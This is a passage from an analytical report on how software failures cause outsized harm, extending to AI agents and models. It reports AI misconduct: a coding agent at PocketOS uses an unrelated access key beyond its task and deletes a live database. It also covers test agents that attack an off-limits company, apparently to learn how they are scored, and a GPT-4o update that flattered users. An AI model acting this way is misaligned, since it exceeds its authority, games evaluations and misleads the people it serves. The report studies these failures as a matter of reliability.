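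His theory predicts that several small failures will combine and that the people in charge will misread them. It fits the blackout well, including the backup server that inherited the stalled program. It also fits much of Knight's morning, when an old routine, a reused flag and a missed server combined, and the attempted repair spread the fault. It fits CrowdStrike less well. The system was tightly coupled, but the failure was simple, since the same file crashed every machine in the same way and one test would have exposed it. Knight's enormous loss wasn't inevitable either, since an ordinary limit would have contained it.

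In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied *high-reliability organisations* such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled yet have few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks by different people, and a culture in which junior staff report mistakes and can halt an operation. On this view, accidents should happen where those habits are missing, as they were in all three cases. FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared what callers told them, nobody at Knight acted on 97 e-mails, and CrowdStrike was reassured about a field by earlier successes, though none of them had used it.

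The weakness of this account is that investigators can find bad habits in almost any organisation after an accident. To test it, we would need to know how many of GE's other customers ran their control rooms better than FirstEnergy did. The industry did not require a monitor for alarm programs until about 2018, which suggests that FirstEnergy was not unusual in lacking one.

Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, treats safety as a problem of control in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that accidents happen when a system fails to enforce its safety limits, often because whoever controls it has a wrong picture of its state. If she is right, failures like these should involve missing feedback or unenforced limits. FirstEnergy's operators had an out-of-date picture of their grid, nothing enforced Knight's limit, and CrowdStrike's validator used a definition with 21 fields when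 the sensor supplied 20.

This theory fits best of the four, but perhaps too well. After any accident, an investigator can describe some limit that would have prevented it, so it is hard to imagine a case that would count against the theory. It is most useful before an accident, when engineers can use it to decide what to look for. Position, as defined here, expresses much the same idea in plainer words.

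Raghavan and Schneier argue that markets reward firms for brittle systems because the firms pay only a fraction of the cost when those systems fail. They add that share prices recover, regulators' penalties are small and insurance absorbs some of the loss. If they are right, firms will underinvest in protection when others bear the harm. That fits CrowdStrike and probably FirstEnergy, whose failure cut off power to people in states it didn't serve. Knight fits less well, because it paid for most of its own mistake.

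Raghavan and Schneier also say that releasing an update in stages is much more expensive, and that for complex software it can take months to do correctly. CrowdStrike was releasing its rules in stages within three weeks of the outage. Cost may have discouraged it earlier, but was evidently not a large obstacle once the company wanted to make the change. They are more convincing when they say that no fixed list of tests will suffice, and that regulators should require firms to keep breaking their own systems deliberately. Netflix does this with a tool called Chaos Monkey, which causes failures so that engineers have to build systems that survive them.

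These four accounts mostly answer different questions, so they conflict less than their supporters suggest. Markets may explain why a firm accepts a dangerous position, and weak control may explain what goes wrong there. The accounts conflict mainly over prevention. If Perrow is right, adding safeguards to a complex system will sometimes cause accidents, and some systems are too dangerous to run. The other three accounts imply that better management, design or incentives can make such systems acceptably safe.

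### The problem with famous failures

People remember these three cases because the harm was large. A sample chosen that way will overrepresent the conditions that make harm large, so it is little help in estimating how often errors in such positions turn out badly.

Suppose that a million software errors occur in a year. Ten thousand of them are in exposed positions, where one in 1,000 leads to disaster, and the other 990,000 are in protected positions, where one in a million does:

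10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 disasters

990,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1 disaster

Ten of the eleven disasters come from errors in exposed positions, but 99.9% of the errors in those positions cause no disaster. A reader who knew only about the disasters would correctly suspect that position matters, but would badly overestimate the danger of any one error. To confirm the suspicion, the reader would also need to know that exposed positions account for only 1% of all errors. If they accounted for ten-elevenths, position would make no difference. In practice, nobody counts how many errors occur in exposed positions and how many occur elsewhere.

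Companies' own reports have the same problem. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, commits to publishing a summary when an event has "broad and significant customer impact" and meets certain other conditions, so most of the errors that its safeguards contained are missing from the public record.

*Hindsight bias* also distorts the picture. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who didn't. In Scientific American's *Is the U.S. Grid Better Prepared to Prevent a Repeat*, one of the blackout's investigators said that people, himself included, had not thought such a large blackout likely. In July 2003 an alarm monitor was one of many things a utility could have spent money on, though its absence looks like a glaring omission now.

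Some people gave warnings in advance. Contributors to a January 2024 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, recall in Just Security (2024) that they had warned of cascading failures caused by technical errors, and call the danger "painfully obvious". But their main concern was the concentration of cloud services in three companies, whereas CrowdStrike's file crashed computers that customers ran themselves. The warning fits the 2025 AWS outage better. A general prediction that something will fail somewhere is bound to come true eventually, and it doesn't identify which system to fix.

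The claim about position can partly avoid hindsight, because an engineer can see before a failure what a system is able to do. In July 2012, anyone at Knight could have found out that nothing would automatically stop the router. A fairer test also compares people or systems within the same incident, since they are all in the sample for the same reason. Three further incidents allow such comparisons, or something close to them.

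### Goldman Sachs and the trades that did not stand

On 20 August 2013, about a year after Knight's loss, Goldman Sachs sent some 16,000 mistaken orders to US options exchanges in less than an hour. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. Goldman kept provisional orders inside its own system to match with customers' orders, and never meant to send them out alone. A configuration error turned them into live orders, each priced at $1, according to the SEC (2015).

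Unlike Knight, Goldman had automatic stops, which blocked outgoing orders when the rate of messages grew too high. They worked, but SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* (2015), a summary of the SEC's order, says that control staff repeatedly lifted the blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. The stops failed to protect the firm because the staff who could lift them did not fully understand its policy on doing so.

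About 1.5 million contracts, representing 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the opening. Goldman faced a potential loss of $500 million, but it lost about $38 million because the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades under their rules on obvious errors. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) attributes both loss figures to the SEC. The exchanges reduced the potential loss by about 92%, although the error itself was unchanged. At Knight, by contrast, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

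This supports the claim that what lies between a system and the world matters a great deal. But the difference between the two firms probably arose partly because Goldman's errors were easier to recognise, and an error has to be recognised before it can be undone. A $1 price for an option worth far more or far less is plainly wrong, so each of Goldman's bad trades was visibly a mistake on its own. Most of Knight's trades were presumably at believable prices, and the mistake was how many there were. The repricing also shifted the cost to the traders on the other side, who lost their gains.

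The SEC also found a fault at Goldman that played no part in the incident. The firm calculated only every 30 minutes how much of its capital limit it had used, and had no automatic way to stop orders once it exceeded the limit. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm would lose about $300 million in 30 minutes. Knight had the same gap, and its losses evidently did not prompt Goldman to fix it within a year.

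### An empty address record at AWS

Late on 19 October 2025, a database service called DynamoDB became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region, a group of data centres that many other services depend on. The cause was a latent race condition, the same class of defect that silenced FirstEnergy's alarms. It lay in the software that kept DynamoDB's entry up to date in the *domain name system* (DNS), which turns the name of an online service into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) describes the sequence:

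1. One program regularly wrote new plans listing the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, each in a different zone, put the plans into effect.
2. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
3. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
4. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
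5. The second copy then deleted that old plan. DynamoDB's main entry was left with no addresses, and in a state that none of the three copies could repair.

AWS ran three copies so that the system would survive the loss of one, and the defect was a collision between two of them. This fits Perrow's warning about backups, but a single copy could have failed for many other reasons, so AWS would not necessarily have done better with one.

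Engineers restored the address records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the wider disruption lasted nearly 12 more hours, more than four-fifths of its total length. AWS's system for managing its physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to reconnect to so many at once that the attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers had to work one out carefully. A backlog then delayed network settings for new machines. Machines without those settings failed health checks, which led automatic systems to take working equipment out of service.

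The harm also depended on what each customer needed. Virtual machines already running in the region kept working throughout, but customers who tried to start new ones got errors. Some customers had copies of their data in other regions and could keep using them. But some users of a data-analysis service could not run queries in any region for a while, because the service checked their credentials in Northern Virginia. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

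AWS's support site shows how hard it is to plan for the right failure. The site moved to another region as designed, and it could bypass its account-checking system if that system didn't respond. But the system returned invalid responses, so the site locked out legitimate users.

The 2025 outage happened even though AWS has a great deal of expertise and strong commercial reasons to stay online. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure in its US-East region that also spread to services that depended on DynamoDB. After the 2025 outage, AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the defect, and began adding a limit on how much capacity a failed health check could remove. The limit will apply whatever causes the next failure, whereas the fix deals with the known race condition.

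### One bad file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's machines sit between websites and their visitors, and filter out traffic from automated programs known as bots. A machine-learning model scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot. The failure on 18 November 2025 came from a change to database permissions, not from the model itself. The change caused duplicate rows in the file that lists the model's inputs, and the oversized file went out to Cloudflare's whole network, where the software could accept no more than 200 inputs. Cloudflare (2025) says that the file normally listed about 60 inputs and that it doubled in size. Those figures do not fully explain how the file exceeded the limit, because twice 60 is well below 200.

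Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, but this did not limit the damage because one faulty query was enough to produce a bad file for every machine. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. The system built a new file every five minutes, and the file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

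The company was also moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one, and both versions received the bad file. The new version crashed, so visitors to websites that used it saw error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors, while customers whose rules didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

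The two versions did the same job and received the same data, so comparing them shows how much the kind of failure matters. Comparing the two groups of customers on the old version isolates the effect of position more cleanly. Both groups received the same wrong score at the same time, but the score had authority, in this report's terms, only over the websites where something acted on it.

At about 13:05, Cloudflare's engineers changed the position of two affected services by making them bypass the new version and fall back on an older one. The bad files kept coming until 14:24, but errors in those services fell soon after the change. Cloudflare doesn't say by how much, and this was not a controlled experiment, because customers had not been assigned to the two versions at random. It is still better evidence than an imagined counterfactual, because the harm fell while the defect remained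 in place.

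## General-purpose AI models in similar positions, and what has gone wrong so far

Cloudflare's bot detector was a specialised model, but general-purpose models now have roles much like those of the software in the three main cases. Some alert operators to what needs their attention, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did. Others act on live systems, as Knight's router did. A company that provides a model can also change it for every user at once, much as CrowdStrike did with its rules.

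### Outage reports in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's transmission grid. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that CAISO was about to test Genie, a generative AI product from the software company Open Access Technology International. CAISO receives reports about lines and power stations that are out of service or soon will be, and its engineers had been searching these reports for keywords by hand. Genie would search and summarise them, and the engineers would still decide what to do.

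In this position a model has almost no authority, but its omissions are hard to notice. An engineer who opens the original report will find out if Genie invented an outage, but nothing prompts anyone to look for an outage it left out. If 100 important reports arrived each day and Genie missed one in 1,000 of them, it would miss one every ten days on average, and an engineer who read only the summaries would never find out.

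CAISO is better protected than FirstEnergy was, because its engineers also have alarms and network models that don't depend on Genie. No accident involving Genie is publicly known. But engineers can come to depend on it more without any change to the software. If its summaries are good for six months, they may stop reading the originals and no longer catch its errors.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

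An *agent* is a model connected to tools, so it can run a command, read the result and choose the next command without a person typing anything. AWS offers one called Kiro, mainly for writing software. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless the user changes that setting.

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent deleted the system's environment to recreate it, and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours, according to unnamed employees who spoke to the Financial Times in February 2026. The employees, one of whom called the result foreseeable, said the engineers had let the agent work without intervention and nobody had required the second person's approval such a change would normally need.

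Amazon disputed most of this in a public reply. It blamed a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual command. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one region. The employees also described a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon denied that it had affected AWS.

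Both explanations can be true, since the permissions made a deletion possible and the agent chose to carry one out. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show that a person would have. Settling the question would require knowing how often engineers and Kiro each respond to this kind of fault by deleting a live environment, and Amazon has published neither figure. It did make peer review mandatory for access to live systems afterwards, so it evidently agreed that a check had been missing.

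### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the live database its customers were using, along with the backups, in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Crane described the sequence roughly like this:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in a *staging environment*, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials.
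2. It looked for another way in and found an access key in an unrelated file. Someone had created the key to manage web addresses.
3. The key also allowed its holder to delete stored data at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, and the volume held live data.
4. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared with it.

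At first, the most recent backup Crane could use was three months old, and customers had to reconstruct their bookings from other records. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Many of his readers blamed him for leaving such a powerful key where the agent could find it. His account is detailed, but it comes from one party to a dispute. He also published the agent's written explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed. This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible answer whether or not it matches the process that caused the disaster.

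The model's position explains much of what happened, whoever was at fault. A key that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a backup stored elsewhere would have limited the harm to a few hours of disruption. The deletion also took only nine seconds, which left no time for a person to step in, whereas Knight's staff had 45 minutes.

### Mistakes and unauthorised actions

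An agent makes an ordinary error when it does something wrong within the task and limits that the responsible people gave it. It acts outside its authorised scope when it does something they had not permitted, even if it was technically able to do it and did it competently.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The agents competently carried out a difficult attack on a target that was off limits, and the breach did not result from a simple slip such as a mistaken command or a misread summary.

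Kiro, by contrast, made an ordinary error on the published facts. Engineers had asked it to fix a system and allowed it to make changes, and it made a bad one. PocketOS is harder to classify. The agent was pursuing its assigned task and seems to have wrongly treated the volume as part of the staging environment, which is an ordinary error. But nobody had told it to look for another key, so that step was unauthorised.

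The older cases are much more useful for understanding the first kind of failure than the second. Knight's router had only one route for sending orders and did not search for others, so any limit placed on that route would have stopped it.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

People who use a model through a chat service usually can't keep the old version when the provider changes it. Developers can often keep their products on a specific version, but for everyone else the provider's tests are the only check before the change reaches them.

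OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas, but OpenAI was more worried that it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025, OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked helpful. Developers train such a model partly with *reward signals*, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

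Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the evaluations and trial had gone well.

That trial was a staged release, the measure that would have limited CrowdStrike's crash to a small fraction of its machines. It failed here because the users in the first stage liked the update's flattery. Monitoring that records a crashed computer as a failure may well record a flattered user as a success. A larger trial would not have helped, because users expose a fault only if they see it as one, and one complaint among thousands of compliments is easy to dismiss.

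This change was easier to reverse because OpenAI owned the servers, so nobody had to repair individual machines in person. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday, which took about a day. But restoring the model did not help anyone who may have already quit a job or stopped taking a medicine because the model encouraged it.

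OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking future releases, even when the evidence was qualitative and the measurements looked good.

### Three bugs that made Claude worse

Anthropic's Claude gave some users noticeably worse answers in August and early September 2025. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company attributed this to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model and denied lowering quality to cope with demand.

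From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different version of the service, designed for very long documents. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the bug much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next ones go there too, so even when the average was a few percent, some people could have problems all day while others had none.

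A misconfiguration on 25 August caused the second bug, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions or introduced obvious mistakes into code.

The third resembles Knight's failed repair. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking from the most likely ones. Anthropic's system spread this calculation across several chips, which handled numbers at different levels of precision, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. Sometimes the system dropped the most probable token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it fixed what it believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a defect in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips.

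All three were ordinary defects in ordinary software that happened to have a model downstream, whereas the Kiro deletion was a mistake by the model itself. The three are therefore the closest match to the historical cases and the least novel.

The three bugs took weeks to find, for reasons somewhat like those that delayed FirstEnergy's operators. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in quality because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' complaints were the best evidence, but the bugs produced different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not at first connect them with that day's routing change.

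### The outages of November 2026

Within a week in November 2026, Microsoft's e-mail service failed worldwide, the US aviation regulator stopped flights nationwide, customers of JPMorgan Chase couldn't complete transactions, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline. Many people suspected AI was the cause. The explanation that gained the most support was that AI models had found so many security flaws that organisations were breaking their own systems by rushing to fix them.

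Microsoft's outage was the largest and the most fully explained. The company's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service. The defect was specific to the way Microsoft had set up those servers. The change that introduced it began rolling out in July, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), and ran for more than three months without trouble. Load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores.

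Three normal conditions together triggered it on 12 November: about 14% of capacity was offline for maintenance, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the same gateways, and North America was reaching its daily peak. The maintenance alone increased the load on each remaining server by about 16% (1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16). When servers stopped responding, the system automatically moved their traffic to the others. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive, and spreading normal traffic evenly across the rest would have given each one five times its usual load.

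The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and caused problems in more than 70 countries, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). British hospitals cancelled some operations. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, patch it, restart it again and put it back. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and any involvement of AI tools. The defect had been in place since July, so it can't have come from a rushed patch in November.

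The aviation failure began the next afternoon, when a contractor's technicians were replacing a router (a device that directs network traffic) in El Dorado, Arkansas. They had tried on 21 October and failed. Bryan Bedford, who heads the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress that on 13 November a technician "forced it through" although a flaw in the fibre optic line was making the router hard to configure. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports his testimony and the account of the contractor, L3Harris, which blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

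Each side puts more of the blame elsewhere. L3Harris can point to a router in Amarillo, Texas, that was installed about three weeks earlier and also malfunctioned, so one technician's impatience in Arkansas is unlikely to be the only cause. Whatever the cause, the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, and its older equipment became unstable. Radar and radio links faltered at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of this failure.

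The technicians were there because the FAA needed to replace a telephone company's ageing copper line with fibre, possibly because the line was due to be discontinued. Nobody has said that they were fixing a security flaw, let alone one that AI had found.

Less is known about what caused the bank's outage. JPMorgan blamed a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems", meaning machines on its own sites, in a statement quoted in The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. An FBI official traced the trouble to a software release the bank had rolled out that morning, according to a Fox Business report cited in Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. The bank hasn't said whether the release was a security patch, a new feature or both. The NSA said only that it had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance".

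### Did AI-found flaws cause any of them?

The best evidence for the patching explanation concerns the NSA and bank outages. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked botched patches to the NSA's outage and to "banking outages". Three unnamed people told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had said much the same to members of Congress. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that report but notes that Stanciuc's own outlet had not verified it.

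These accounts are second-hand, though the people giving them may well have heard first-hand accounts. Warner was more careful than his spokesperson. In a statement quoted in Republic World's *NSA Internal Network Goes Offline Amid Week Of US System Outages*, he said that the causes still had to be established, but that the evidence so far pointed to legitimate efforts to secure systems.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that many organisations were patching old systems at the same time. He also said there was no sign that the outages were related. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) reports the second remark, and also reports that several security experts thought patching was the likely cause. Clayton's two statements are consistent, because organisations can rush to patch for the same reason and still have outages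 caused by different defects.

| Outage | Confirmed by the organisation responsible | Link to AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–14 November | Latent defect from a July change, exposed by heavy load | None in its report, which rules out AI tools |
| FAA, 13 November | Router installation that flooded the network; details disputed | None claimed by the FAA or its contractor |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug | Alleged at second hand |
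| NSA, 17 November | Problem during scheduled maintenance | Alleged at second hand |

The explanation is plausible in general, whether or not it accounts for what happened that week. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc cites. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

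Suppose that each fix has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something important, independently of the others. The chance that a month's fixes cause at least one such failure is then:

1 − 0.9999^170 ≈ 1.7%

1 − 0.9999^1,400 ≈ 13%

The risk rises nearly eightfold even if engineers test each fix as carefully as before. If they test less carefully because there are so many fixes, it rises further. Some of the hurry may be unnecessary, since attackers were known to have used 1,363, or 1.4%, of the about 100,000 flaws made public in 2026, according to a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck quoted by Vicens and Anand. But nobody knows in advance exactly which flaws attackers will use, and attackers have AI models too.

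Even if hurried patches did bring down a bank and an intelligence agency's network, the AI models made no error. They found real flaws, as people had asked them to, and the failures would have come from how people handled the resulting workload. These outages shouldn't be counted alongside Kiro, although AI contributed to them by creating that workload.

### How the harm compares

No confirmed ordinary error by a general-purpose model has yet caused measured harm close to that of the blackout, Knight's loss or the CrowdStrike outage.

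| Error | Known effect | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro | One cost-tracking service interrupted in one region for 13 hours | How much the agent's choice mattered, given the permissions |
| PocketOS | One small company's data deleted, then recovered | Rests largely on the founder's account |
| GPT-4o update | Flattering answers for several days to a service with about 500 million weekly users | Nobody has measured the harm |
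| Claude bugs | Worse answers for about a month, affecting up to 16% of one model's requests in an hour | Effect on users' work |

Conventional software caused the costliest outage on record from late 2026. The estimated loss from that Microsoft outage, $7 billion, is larger than the $5.4 billion estimated for the CrowdStrike outage, although the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of loss.

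The lack of an AI disaster is only mildly reassuring. Nobody publishes how many agents have access to live systems, so we can't calculate an incident rate from the handful of known cases. Companies also have little reason to announce small failures. The Kiro incident became public about two months after it happened, and only because employees talked to a newspaper.

The GPT-4o update is the one case where the comparison might be wrong. It reached perhaps ten times as many people as the blackout, and the harm, if there was much, would have been spread thinly among them. If the update led one user in a million into a seriously bad decision, that would be about 500 people, and at one in 10,000 it would be 50,000. OpenAI's account gives no basis for choosing between those figures. Families have since sued the company over suicides they say GPT-4o encouraged, but those cases cover much longer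 periods, and OpenAI disputes the claims. Harm from the update would also be harder to trace than a blackout, which leaves a record at every substation, because someone who took bad advice from the chatbot in April 2025 may not know that the model was different that week.

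## Whether the precedents apply to AI models

No general-purpose model played a part in the blackout, Knight's loss or the CrowdStrike outage, so an argument has to connect them to such models. It has four premises:

1. In some positions, an ordinary error does outsized harm.
2. General-purpose models make ordinary errors, at rates that are hard to bound.
3. Organisations are giving these models such positions.
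4. The checks that were missing in the three cases are often missing for these models too.

If all four are true, an ordinary error by a model could do outsized harm.

The historical cases mainly support premise 1, because a change of position alone would have prevented most of the harm at Knight and CrowdStrike. They provide no evidence about how often models err or where companies place them. Premise 2 depends on research on how reliable agents are, and premise 3 depends on placements such as Genie, Kiro and the coding agent at PocketOS. Premise 4 has the least support, because it rests on a few incidents and on studies of people who review a model's work.

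The argument also requires the same system to be in a dangerous position and to lack checks. Outage reports matter a great deal to California's grid, but its engineers have sources of warning besides Genie. Many models with no checks write advertising copy, where a mistake does little harm. If organisations always protected the dangerous positions, the argument would fail even if most other systems lacked checks. PocketOS is evidence that the two conditions do occur together, since its agent could delete live data and nothing stopped it, but PocketOS was a small company.

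### Whether an agent can do the same thing twice

A company that puts an AI agent in charge of refunds needs to know whether the agent will treat the same request the same way tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this consistency on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests web research and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times.

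Where possible, the researchers turned off the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random, but the results still varied. Likely reasons include rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the way a busy server groups requests.

Their measure of *outcome consistency* is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

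On the airline tasks, Princeton reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 60.3% of the time, with an average outcome consistency of 0.795. For the later GPT-5.5, Princeton gives 79.5% and 0.829, so success rose much more than consistency. The second score also shows roughly how many tasks had mixed results:

(1 − 0.829) ÷ (1 − 0.04) ≈ 18%

(1 − 0.829) ÷ (1 − 0.36) ≈ 27%

GPT-5.5 therefore sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on about five to seven of the 26 tasks. A customer who repeated one of those requests could get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next.

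An AI judge also checked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount. It found them in 6.4% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 5.1% for GPT-5.2, but with only 26 tasks, that difference doesn't mean much. Among the 15 models, the newest generally broke fewer rules. Wrong amounts were the most common violation.

Another way to measure reliability is to count the tasks that an agent completes on every attempt. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of shop-assistant tasks on a single try but only 25% on all eight of eight tries. If every attempt had carried the same independent risk of failure, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The gap means that failures clustered in some tasks and that the agent could do others dependably.

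Their own study covers ten open-source models, 396 tasks and 23,392 runs. The tasks would take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to more than two hours. In programming, the average share of each task that agents got right fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The most capable models were the most likely to lapse into using their tools without a coherent plan, which happened in up to 19% of runs. The researchers attribute this to the ambitious strategies those models attempt.

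*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) deserves less weight. It projects from an average reliability of 61% per step that agents would finish 42% of eight-step tasks and 24% of hundred-step tasks. But an agent with 61% reliability at every step would finish only 2% of eight-step tasks, so the projection can't follow from that average alone. Perhaps a few nearly perfect models keep the hundred-step figure up while the others fail early.

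All these studies measure how often agents fail, which is only loosely related to how much harm the failures do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic. Two agents with the same success rate could therefore cause vastly different amounts of harm.

### Half the time and nearly always

METR's best-known measure of progress is a model's *50% horizon*, the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people complete most of a set of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and each agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people needed. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons.

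GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A manager could learn not to give GPT-5 the tasks it always fails, but the mixed ones are harder to manage because success on one attempt is a poor predictor of success on the next.

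In a note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. At *p* = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, so (1/4)^(1/*β*) = 1/5 and 1/*β* ≈ 1.16. At *p* = 0.99 the bracket equals 1/99:

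600 minutes × (1/99)^1.16 ≈ 3 minutes

A model with an even chance of finishing a ten-hour job might be 99% reliable only on jobs of about three minutes. This calculation illustrates how wide the gap can be, but it can't establish how long a job any real model can finish 99% of the time, because METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers and may fit badly at the extremes.

In a separate note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none could be faulty. This matches the rule of three: if an agent completes 300 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. An agent with that record could still fail ten times a day in 1,000 jobs. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 tasks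 without a failure.

Even then, the bound covers only work that resembles the tests. CrowdStrike's 17 successful tests and releases provided no evidence about the field they never used. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals. When METR applied the same method to tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* warns that people can read too much into even the 80% figures, because the tasks are unrealistic.

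Premise 2 is weaker for narrow jobs. A company that uses a model only to sort invoices can test it on 30,000 old invoices whose correct categories it already knows. That would give a useful bound on the model's error rate, as long as new invoices look like the old ones and the provider doesn't change the model. A general agent with access to a live system is harder to test, because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything it might have to do.

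### How a model's error differs from a software defect

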